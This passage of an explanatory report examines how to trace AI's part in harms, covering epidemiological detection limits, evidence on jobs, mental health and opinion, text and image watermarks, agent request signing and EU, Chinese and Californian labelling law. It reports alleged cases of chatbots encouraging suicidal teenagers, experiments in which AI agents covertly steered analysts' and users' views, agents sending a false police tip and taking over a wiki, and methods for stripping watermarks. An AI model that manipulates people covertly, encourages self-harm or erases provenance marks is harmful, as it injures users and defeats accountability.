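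If AI causes a harm within hours, the harm should become less common during an outage of the AI system. Suppose a ten-hour outage cut off all billion users in the dosing example. They would normally have about 176 accidents in that time, and without AI they would have 160. Chance alone typically shifts such a count by about 13, so a drop of 16 during one outage could easily be chance, even with perfect worldwide records. Researchers would have to combine many outages and allow for people who switched to a rival's model. A ban lasts longer and could reveal slower harms, but people may get around it, and a government may impose it because the harm was already increasing.

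AI companies have the best records of who used which model and when. They could also release a new model to a random half of their users first, which would create a comparison group of millions. But they generally don't have records of what happened to those users afterward. The Vioxx researchers could use family doctors' records because the prescriptions and the heart attacks were in the same files. To study the dosing accidents, someone would have to link chatbot accounts to hospital records, which raises privacy problems.

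### When every decision is on file

An AI system that screens job applicants, approves loans or sets insurance premiums is much easier to study. The company can record every application and decision, so there is no doubt about who was exposed or what the system decided. The outcomes are also common.

Suppose a bank's system refuses 40% of applicants under 50 and 44% of older applicants with similar finances. This is again a 10% rise, but refusals are common, so the formula needs r₀(1 − r₀) + r₁(1 − r₁) in place of r₀ + r₁, which gives about 2,400 applications per group instead of 11.8 million person-years. An auditor with the bank's files could find the pattern in an afternoon, but a refused applicant of 60 sees only one letter, and that refusal could be justified.

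If the bank has kept the version of the system that made the decision, the auditor can also resubmit the 60-year-old's application with only the age changed to 40. If the system now approves the loan, age made the difference in that case. Greenland and Robins's objection doesn't apply here, because the auditor observes what would have happened, which researchers studying hospital patients can only infer from a group. The test is harder if the system never receives the applicant's age but infers it from other details, because the auditor has to decide which of those details to change.

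Even a clear pattern of age discrimination doesn't show that the AI made discrimination worse. The loan officers may have refused older applicants just as often before the bank bought the system. To find out, the auditor would need the officers' past decisions on applicants with similar finances, and the date the AI took over. In the Dutch childcare-benefit case, nobody could establish that date.

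## What have studies shown about AI's effects on jobs, mental health and opinion?

Researchers have found decent evidence that fewer young people are getting jobs in occupations exposed to AI, weak evidence that AI has a small effect on loneliness, and strong evidence that chatbots can change opinions in experiments. They haven't yet shown that AI has caused any of these harms across a whole population, though many people suspect it has. A bank can record every loan its AI system refuses, but nobody has a similar record of the people who lost a job, became lonelier or changed their minds because of AI.

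### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs in the United States that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a consultancy that tracks announced job cuts, counted 193,226 from 2023 to October 2026. The two counts presumably overlap a lot, though nobody has published by how much. Both are based on the reasons employers give and don't estimate how many of those jobs would still exist without AI.

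Employers may exaggerate AI's part in job cuts. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to say that AI has made it more efficient, because that sounds better to investors. It's hard to know how often this happens, but the reasons companies give change much faster than the technology does. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* gives Challenger's monthly figures for cuts attributed to AI, which were 38,579 in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few big announcements probably explain much of the variation. The figures count announced cuts, some of which may never take place.

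The count can also miss jobs that AI eliminated, because it leaves out hiring freezes and posts that companies don't refill. If four people leave a customer service team of 20 in a year and the company gives their work to a chatbot, the team shrinks by a fifth without any layoffs. Goldman used its own model to estimate AI's negative effect at about 11,000 jobs a month in June, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs ocenił, że zatrudnienie przy centrach danych przekroczyło trend*. The 208,000 announced layoffs average about 5,000 a month. The two figures cover different periods, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how many lost jobs the announcements miss.

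The best evidence against a large effect on jobs is a survey that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published on December 1, 2026. Infobae reports that it covered more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries. Over the previous year, 11% of the companies that use AI had reduced their staff, compared with 12% of those that don't. Among the companies that use AI and made cuts, 9% said AI was an important factor and another 24% said it was a minor one. So about 1% of the companies using AI had cut staff and considered AI an important reason.

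This is good evidence that AI wasn't causing widespread job losses in those countries, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects. Companies that are doing well may be more likely to adopt AI, and without any effect from AI, they would have cut fewer jobs than other companies. A company can also replace trainees with experienced people while keeping the same number of staff. Among employers that gave AI some role in their cuts, 47% said inexperienced staff had suffered more, and 9% said experienced staff had.

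National statistics are too noisy to determine AI's effect on jobs. American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. The government revised its job figures for September and October down by a combined 78,000. With revisions that large, an effect of 11,000 jobs a month could easily go undetected.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI has affected jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared employment in each group before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

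Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, which makes an industry-wide downturn a less likely explanation.

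The shortfall came from reduced hiring. Compared with other young workers, those in exposed occupations didn't become more likely to leave or lose their jobs. This helps explain how AI could have a substantial effect that barely shows up in layoff announcements. Reduced hiring also makes the harm hard for its victims to recognise, because a graduate who applies for 50 jobs and gets none can't tell whether employers would have advertised more jobs without AI.

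Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used published data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those where they mostly use it to help them work. Young people's employment fell where automation was common, but showed no similar pattern where AI mainly helped. A general downturn in hiring wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

But there are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole shortfall. The most serious is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, and something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates. In one version of the analysis, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 17.9 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees reduces it to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8.0 points, with a margin of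 error that includes zero.

The figure adjusted for education may be too low. AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education could remove part of AI's real effect along with the effects of other causes.

The timing is also disputed. In January, Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed. Theirs is one of several studies that found exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. The Stanford researchers replied in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that higher interest rates don't explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Their August update supports this. Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates changed the gap by only 0.1 points, and the shortfall widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked.

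The update also includes the caveat that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. By November 2022, though, exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, so their later decline wasn't simply a return to normal. Another weakness is that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. That seems right, and AI could account for anywhere from very little to nearly all of the shortfall.

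Studying single occupations where AI does much of the work may give a firmer answer. Infobae cites a September 2026 Goldman analysis that found employment in American call centres 39% below its trend, though some of those jobs may have moved abroad. Across all occupations in the United States, Canada and France, the same analysis linked an extra 10% of exposure to AI with employment growth only 0.1 percentage points lower per year.

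### What a chat log can show about one person

The most detailed evidence on mental health comes from individual cases, because chatbots keep conversations that relatives can sometimes read after a death. Adam Raine, a Californian, died by suicide at 16, and his parents sued OpenAI in 2025. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that they produced his chat logs and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied the allegations, questioned whether the death could be attributed to any "cause", and said that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

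As with Amazon's coding agent, the two sides agree that someone used the AI system but disagree about whether it caused the harm. A log can show exactly what the chatbot wrote and when, and whether it suggested getting help, but not what the person would have done without the conversation or what else was happening in their life.

The order of events can still be informative. A Lebanese couple sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the death of their 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives the family's account. He had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, mostly for things like homework and hiking routes. In January he asked it about Stoicism, and over the next three months the conversations turned to nihilism. On March 30 he asked it about ending his life, and he died by suicide on April 22.

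These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. According to the complaint, as summarised in IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), the chatbot led him into these discussions unprompted. The full log could help to check this. If ChatGPT introduced the darker ideas and returned to them after he had changed the subject, the claim would be much stronger than if it had answered questions he kept asking. The family also says the police found no family or emotional cause and identified the conversations as a contributing factor. Teenagers can hide distress from their families, so not finding another cause is limited evidence.

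The order of events is weaker evidence of cause when an illness develops gradually. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the legal groups representing the family in the Habib case, announced two other lawsuits. According to IT-Online, the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more often and about stranger things, so a log of increasingly strange conversations could record either the cause of the illness or its early symptoms.

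A chatbot can also worsen a crisis that it didn't start, and the added harm would still be AI-caused. A lawsuit over the killing of a woman in Connecticut in August 2025 alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's mental health crisis and failed to direct him to professional help. The son also took his own life. To test such a claim, experts would have to judge how the crisis would have developed if ChatGPT had responded better or not at all.

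Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common such harms are. A case reaches court only if someone finds the chat log, suspects the chatbot and can get a lawyer. Lawsuits also leave out the times a chatbot helps, such as by persuading someone in crisis to call a friend, and the family may never hear about those.

### Signs of crisis among users

AI companies can see many more conversations than courts can. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

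These figures show that the problem matters, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused any of it. In American government surveys, around 5% of adults report serious thoughts of suicide in the past year. A service with hundreds of millions of users will therefore have many such users even if it has no effect on anyone's mental health. Some of them may turn to it because they are in crisis. A chatbot that comforts people well could even attract more people in distress, which would raise their share of its users.

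Companies also have to rely on software to find these conversations, and because the true share is so small, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the estimate. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged just 0.1% of ordinary users, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of a reported share of 0.15%. Researchers would learn more if OpenAI followed the same users over time or compared users randomly assigned to different versions of a model.

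### Two weeks without AI, and a year with a companion

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned regular ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or, in the control group, one day. A browser extension blocked the services. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* reports the results for the 625 American participants, over 84% of whom mainly used AI for productivity.

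The people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the control group, and the difference lasted at least two weeks after they could use it again. They also reported seeing more people in person. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they used to give to AI. Their emotional state and general well-being didn't detectably change.

The loneliness finding is plausible but fragile. The effect was 0.10, and the researchers designed the study to detect effects of 0.3 or more. If AI had no effect on any of the study's four main outcomes and the outcomes were independent, at least one would still produce a result this strong about 11% of the time. About 26% of the control group also dropped out, compared with 14% of the group that gave up AI. If the people who left the control group tended to be busy and sociable, those who remained would look lonelier for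 reasons unrelated to AI.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, and followed up about a year later. Using the characters for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. The study did not randomly assign people to use the characters this way, so some may have turned to them because they were already losing touch with their friends. Only 37% answered the second survey, and the researchers' adjustment for this works only if they correctly modeled who was likely to return.

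Both studies suggest that AI can replace some human contact, and their agreement is mildly reassuring because they have different weaknesses. Neither provides much evidence about suicide or psychosis. The American suicide rate is about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, the same rate as in the earlier hypothetical example of dosing accidents, so detecting a 10% rise would take nearly 12 million person-years in each group. The experiment followed 625 participants for two weeks, which is about 24 person-years in total.

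### Eight weeks of covert argument

The evidence on opinion is stronger, because researchers can safely assign people to an argument at random and measure the result with a short survey. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
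- Another had an ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining participants had the ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The covert effect may be small partly because people had little exposure to the arguments, since those who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may rarely bring up economic policy. The estimate is also uncertain. If the groups were of equal size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that, but the true effect of covert argument could still be zero or a few times larger than the estimate. Even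 at the high end of that range, it would be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. That seems right for ordinary political arguments. The effects of open persuasion also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI shifted views by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, 1.9 points remained. Expert human persuaders initially shifted views by 7.3 points, and their remaining effect was too small to detect. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), effects faded more slowly in earlier experiments, with about half left after a month in Britain and a third in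 the United States.

Covert influence can be much stronger when people don't have a settled view. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts evaluated an invented farming programme with the help of AI agents. For each technical choice, the researchers randomly chose which of two reasonable options the agent would favour, without telling the analysts. Analysts who began with a preference changed it 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

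Although 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, only 15% openly acknowledged borrowing them. The researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences, so everyday influence may be weaker. But the result suggests that asking people whether AI changed their minds would miss many cases.

### Could a shift of one point be seen outside an experiment?

A small shift in public opinion caused by an AI system would probably not be detected as AI-caused. Suppose a company's chatbot covertly argued for one side of a policy that half the public supported. To reliably detect a shift of 1 percentage point among users, researchers would need to question about 39,000 users and 39,000 similar non-users. For a shift of 21 points, about 80 people in each group would be enough. If a third of the public used the chatbot, a 1-point shift among users would move national opinion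 by a third of a point. To detect that, polls before and after would need about 350,000 people each, and news events and changes in who answers polls would easily cause bigger movements.

The shift might still matter in a very close vote, if people voted according to their opinion of the policy. The chatbot's logs or instructions would be far better evidence of the company's interference than any poll.

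AI could also change people's opinions without changing the average opinion. In the days before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same political questions with the chatbot's memory on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by about 0.10 standard deviations, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). The results are preliminary, and the study did not measure what users believed afterwards. If such answers do change people's opinions, Democrats and Republicans would move apart, but the overall average in a poll might stay the same.

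Some people find the lack of visible effects reassuring. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies hasn't translated into real-world persuasion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) thinks real influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

Figures from one political consultancy show part of the reason. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that it sent voters over 3 million AI-powered text messages, which led to about 35,000 conversations. If each conversation had the lasting 1.9-point effect found in the study of expert persuaders, the whole effort would have changed about 670 minds across several campaigns.

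The election results are less informative. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that campaigns spent over $187 million to promote nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly for the Republicans. The Democrats won a landslide, as many polls had predicted, and two candidates attacked in the advertisements won their races. Nobody could tell from the results whether those candidates would have won by a point more without the advertisements, so the lack of a visible effect is almost no evidence against a shift that small, though it is decent evidence against a shift of 21 points.

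### Which of the three is easiest to trace?

Effects on jobs are the easiest to trace across a whole population. Firms already record every employee each month, so researchers can find a fall in hiring that no victim has reported. They can also estimate people's exposure to AI from their occupations, without knowing who used a chatbot. They must still separate the effect of AI from everything else that affected the same occupations. Data on which firms adopted AI, and when, would help, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that those firms differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

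Mental harm is easier to trace to AI in an individual case than a lost job or a changed opinion, because the chat log may contain the exact words that someone read before a crisis. There is no similar record for a young person whom nobody hired. But the most serious mental harms are so rare that measuring how often they occur would require both AI companies' usage data and health records for millions of people.

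AI's effects on opinion are easier to study by experiment than its effects on jobs or mental health, but they are probably the hardest of the three to trace afterward. Researchers needed only a few thousand volunteers and eight weeks to compare covert and open persuasion under controlled conditions. Outside an experiment, there is usually no record of what people believed beforehand, and they may sincerely think they reached their new opinion alone.

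## Can labels, watermarks and logs make AI's part traceable?

Investigators usually start looking for AI's part in a harm after the harm has happened, when much of the evidence may be gone. AI systems can instead leave a provenance record as they work. A company can hide a statistical pattern in its model's text, attach a signed note to an image, or have its agents identify themselves to each website they visit. Governments have begun to require some of these measures, and a major EU deadline passed on December 2, 2026.

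An ordinary detector relies on existing differences between human and AI writing, and a new model can shrink those differences without anyone intending it. A mark is a difference that the AI company adds on purpose and knows how to look for. According to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), the EU made AI companies responsible for marking AI output because later checks often couldn't reliably establish whether a person or an AI had made something. But marking requires the AI company's cooperation, whereas anyone can run a detector on any text.

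### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Often several words would do equally well, and a watermark influences the choice among them.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known method in 2023. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) describes how it works:

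1. Before each token, the software uses the preceding text to put part of the vocabulary on a "green" list. The list looks random and keeps changing, but anyone with the secret key can work it out again.
2. The software makes the green tokens somewhat more likely, then picks one as usual.
3. To test a text, someone with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens.
4. They compare the count with what chance would produce.

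Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green at each step. A person writing without the key should use about 100 green tokens. If the watermark raises the green share to 65%, the AI's text will have about 130. The standard score, which *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) also uses, is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

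Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The AI's text scores (130 − 100) / √50, or about 4.2. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked texts of that length would score that high by chance.

The score depends heavily on the text's length. A 50-token text with the same green share would score only about 2.1, which isn't convincing. The EU's code of practice exempts texts under 200 tokens for this reason, according to *Claude will begin digitally watermarking marking AI-generated text and images* in Tom's Hardware.

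Editing weakens the pattern. Suppose someone rewrites the 200-token text so that only 80 tokens keep the original bias. About 52 of those will be green, along with 60 of the other 120, and the score falls to 1.7. Roughly 1 in 20 unmarked texts would score at least that high. But a 1,200-token article rewritten to the same degree would still score about 4.2. In 2023 tests on research models, Kirchenbauer and colleagues needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark after people had heavily paraphrased the text, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

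The big advantage of watermarks over ordinary detectors is that their false positive rate can be calculated from a formula, so it shouldn't matter whether the writer is a novelist or a student working in a second language. But the formula assumes that each token is an independent draw, as *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) notes, so very repetitive text could produce more false alarms than the formula predicts.

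*More Haste, Less Speed* also reports that most watermark tests resemble this one, including the test for Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude and compares it to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game is the same for the players, but someone who knew about pi and saw all the moves could work out where they came from.

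A watermark is weaker where the model has little choice of words. Android Authority cites Anthropic's example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's "Principia", where the only accurate next word is "Mathematica". Code often has to be exact too, so a single line like the one that broke the hospital's payment run could carry almost no watermark.

### Signed notes on images and video

Images and video can carry information stored outside the content. The main standard, C2PA, attaches a note that can record which tool made the file and when. The tool computes a short code from the file's contents, puts it in the note and signs the note with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the contents, they will no longer match the code.

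The EU's code of practice requires information in a file's metadata to be digitally signed and, where possible, time-stamped. It doesn't name a standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the criteria.

A signed note is much better evidence than a detector's result, because nobody can forge it without the company's key. But it is easy to lose by accident. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Watermark Arrives as EU Fines for Non-Compliance Reach €15M* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that taking a screenshot, converting the format or saving the file again can remove it.

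A watermark in the pixels or the sound can fill this gap. Infostart reports that such watermarks can survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots, so an investigator may still find one after the signed note is gone. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's announcement covered only the signed note for images, although the code of practice also calls for a watermark.

### Who marks what, and who can check

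Anthropic watermarks text from every Claude model launched since August 2, 2026, and is adding watermarks to older models. New Atlas' *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* reports that the watermarking applies worldwide because Anthropic doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. The watermarking also covers other companies' products that use Claude, which helps an investigator who knows only that an unnamed chatbot was involved.

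OpenAI was slower to watermark text. IBTimes UK reported in August that the company had held off because of concerns about false positives and competition. On October 5, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* set out a phased plan under which researchers get access to the detector first. OpenAI already offers public tools for recognising its images and audio, but it calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. According to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), Google has put SynthID into its own products and is working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI.

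TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026). Those tags come from creators' disclosures and detectors as well as from marks, so the total can't be used to tell how reliably the marks work or how many AI videos have no tag.

A victim may not be able to check a text for a watermark. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some business customers. A patient who suspects that a chatbot wrote a dangerous leaflet would need to ask one of them for help. A detector also works only with the right key, so an investigator who doesn't know which company's model to suspect may have to try several detectors. Companies have a reason to limit access, because anyone with a detector can use it to check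 whether they have successfully removed a watermark.

### No watermark survives everything

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that under certain assumptions no watermark can be "strong", meaning that an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the output much worse. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a version is still good, and can make small random changes that often keep it good. Even without the secret key, the attacker can repeat these changes until the output differs so much from the original that the watermark fades.

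Zhang and colleagues also removed watermarks in practice, defeating three schemes for text, including the green-list method, and two for images. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, which seems right because better models should be better at both assessing quality and editing.

The proof matters most for fraud, propaganda and cheating, where someone has a reason to hide AI's involvement, and much less for accidents. A reporter who lets a chatbot draft an article about a dialysis clinic and doesn't notice that it is wrong probably hasn't tried to remove a watermark. The proof doesn't rule out a watermark that survives ordinary copying and light editing, which would be enough for many investigations.

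### Getting agents to identify themselves

A watermark is little use when an agent deletes a record or fills in a form, because the action contains few words or none. For agents on the web, the leading proposal is Web Bot Auth, a method of signing requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. An agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. The agent signs its requests to a website, and the website checks the signatures against the public key.

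With a signature like this, the Philadelphia police's server could have recorded on July 18 that Anthropic's software had sent the false tip, 81 days before Anthropic told them. The website could also have set aside every signed submission for a person to check. In the German wiki case, a signature would have shown at once whose agents had taken over the site.

But a valid signature may not cover everything an agent sends. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), an earlier draft, requires the signature to cover the website's address, the signature's creation and expiry times, and the key's identifier. TinyFish, a company that writes about web agents, points out that covering the specific page and the content of the request is optional. If an agent leaves them out, a website can show that the agent contacted it at 11:27 p.m., but the signature doesn't prove what the agent submitted.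 The website also has to store the signatures, which ordinary logs may not include.

Some companies have begun to adopt the method, though it isn't yet an internet standard. Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent, that Google is experimenting with signatures, and that Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Vercel can check them. Operators have a practical reason to join, because websites can let signed agents through without the puzzles they use to keep bots out (Raman, *AWS Just Backed Signed Bot Traffic. Here's How HTTP Message Signatures Work*). An attacker has no such reason to sign honestly. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) adds that even a verified agent can do something the website's owner doesn't want.

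Inside an organisation, the simplest remedy is to give each agent its own account. If the hospital clerk's agent had had its own account, the log would show that the agent deleted the dialysis supplier's record, and the hospital could have denied it permission to delete anything. Microsoft has offered such accounts since 2025 through Entra Agent ID, which lists a company's agents in the same directory as its staff and can name a human sponsor for each. A separate account doesn't help if the clerk lets an agent work in a browser where the clerk is already logged in.

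An identifier that names a responsible person is like the operator IDs that exchanges require for trades. Web Bot Auth's key identifies only the agent's operator, which may be an AI company with millions of users. An identifier could instead work like a car's number plate. The website would see only a number, and the operator would reveal the user's name under a court order. That would help trace harmful actions, but it would also let websites follow a user's agent around the web unless the number changed often.

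For software, the equivalent is recording authorship when a programmer saves a change. Several coding agents already add a co-author line by default. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool and model, and lets only a person take legal responsibility for the change. Recording authorship this way is far more reliable than running a detector on unlabelled changes, but it still depends on programmers' honesty.

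### What the law requires

Labelling laws have come into force quickly, and more duties are due:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | China's rules on visible and hidden labels |
| August 2, 2026 | EU transparency duties, with extra time to mark the output of existing systems |
| August 2, 2026 | California's duties for large providers of AI images, video and audio |
| December 2, 2026 | EU marking duty for systems already on the market before August 2 |
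| January 1, 2027 | California's duty for large platforms to look for provenance data |
| January 1, 2028 | California's duty for makers of new cameras and other recording devices to offer a hidden mark |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make the text, images, audio and video their systems produce machine-detectable as AI-made. Organisations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Hamit reports that checking only the spelling, grammar or formatting doesn't count as a review. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

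The December date comes from an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which gave existing systems four extra months to start marking their output. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that this period has ended. It's too early to know how many companies have complied.

The Commission published the EU's code of practice on June 10, 2026, as a voluntary way to show compliance with the law. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers and 192 to the section for organisations that use AI. The providers that signed include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three Chinese developers known for open-weight models, are not on the list, but the law applies to them in the EU whether they sign or not.

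The law leaves a large gap for anyone investigating software. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission's guidelines exempt source code from marking, along with short outputs, translations and standard editing. Developers can therefore still choose whether to credit an AI as co-author of a commit, even though a flaw in code can do far more damage than an unlabelled press release.

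China's rules require visible labels on content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in files. The hidden label contains the name of the service that made the file and a reference number for the content. Platforms must check for these labels and warn viewers when they find one. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the service must then keep a log for at least six months. An investigator could use the reference number and the log to find out who requested a harmful video, as long as the hidden label survived and six months hadn't passed.

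California's law applies to publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors. Providers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation. Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that they must also offer users a visible label and give the public a detection tool. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) requires that tool to be free, so a Californian who suspects a cloned voice message may be able to check the recording without going through the police. TechInformed notes that the duties don't cover text, and that lawmakers are already considering changes. (The State Senate's announcement has August 1 in its title, but the bill says August 2.)

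### What marks miss

Output from open-weight models is the hardest to trace. A developer can put a watermark in the software it distributes with a model, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can change that software. Article 50 also applies to open-source systems, but regulators can't easily inspect millions of private computers. People can also run watermarked text through a private model, which Infostart says destroys the watermark. So a determined criminal can avoid marks even if every large AI company obeys the law.

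Work that mixes human and AI effort causes the opposite problem. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person may carry Claude's mark even if Claude only cleaned it up or translated it. Android Authority says that when Claude proofreads, the watermark is only in its corrections, so lightly corrected text should get a low watermark score. But when Claude translates, it picks every word. If a reporter wrongly writes in Hungarian that a dialysis clinic has closed and Claude translates the article into English, the translation could score as high as an article Claude invented. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* reports that Anthropic itself says a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text.

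An investigator then needs the log of the conversation. A watermark lasts as long as the text, but the company may delete the log after 30 days. Claude's watermark also contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation, so an investigator can't use it to find the right log even if the log still exists. The AI Act will require companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but the Digital Omnibus postponed this requirement to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. An ordinary chatbot or coding assistant often won't count as high-risk.

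Keeping full chatbot logs for years would help investigators but greatly reduce users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and a thief or a government could use a permanent archive against them. For content that is hard to mark, a draft of the EU code suggested that providers could keep fingerprints of their output, according to Mondaq. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text, and the provider can later check whether another text matches it. Fingerprints reveal much less than full transcripts, but a simple one stops matching if someone changes a word, and it can't show what the user asked for.

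Supporters of marking have a good case that partial coverage still helps. Suppose half the texts that reach an investigator come from AI, and 60% of those carry a readable mark. Finding a mark would make AI involvement nearly certain. Finding none would reduce the chance of AI authorship from 50% to about 29%, which is useful but far from conclusive. If only 10% of AI texts had a readable mark, its absence would reduce the chance only to 47%, while its presence would be as informative as before. But people might learn to assume that unmarked text was written by humans, which would make the most deceptive material look more trustworthy.

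Even a perfect mark shows only that AI was involved in a harm, not whether the harm would have happened without it. Marks could help answer that question indirectly by supplying the records of AI exposure that researchers lack when they study chatbots and health. With reliable authorship records from many software companies, researchers could compare how often AI-written and human-written code changes of similar difficulty fail. But if AI also wrote many of the unmarked changes, the comparison would understate any difference.

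## Do incident reports and databases catch harms not known to involve AI?

Labels, watermarks and logs only help people who think to check them, and nobody has a reason to check when a failure looks ordinary. Nearly all public databases of AI incidents, and nearly all laws that make companies report such incidents, have a similar limitation, because they depend on someone having already connected the harm with AI.

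### How a case gets into a database

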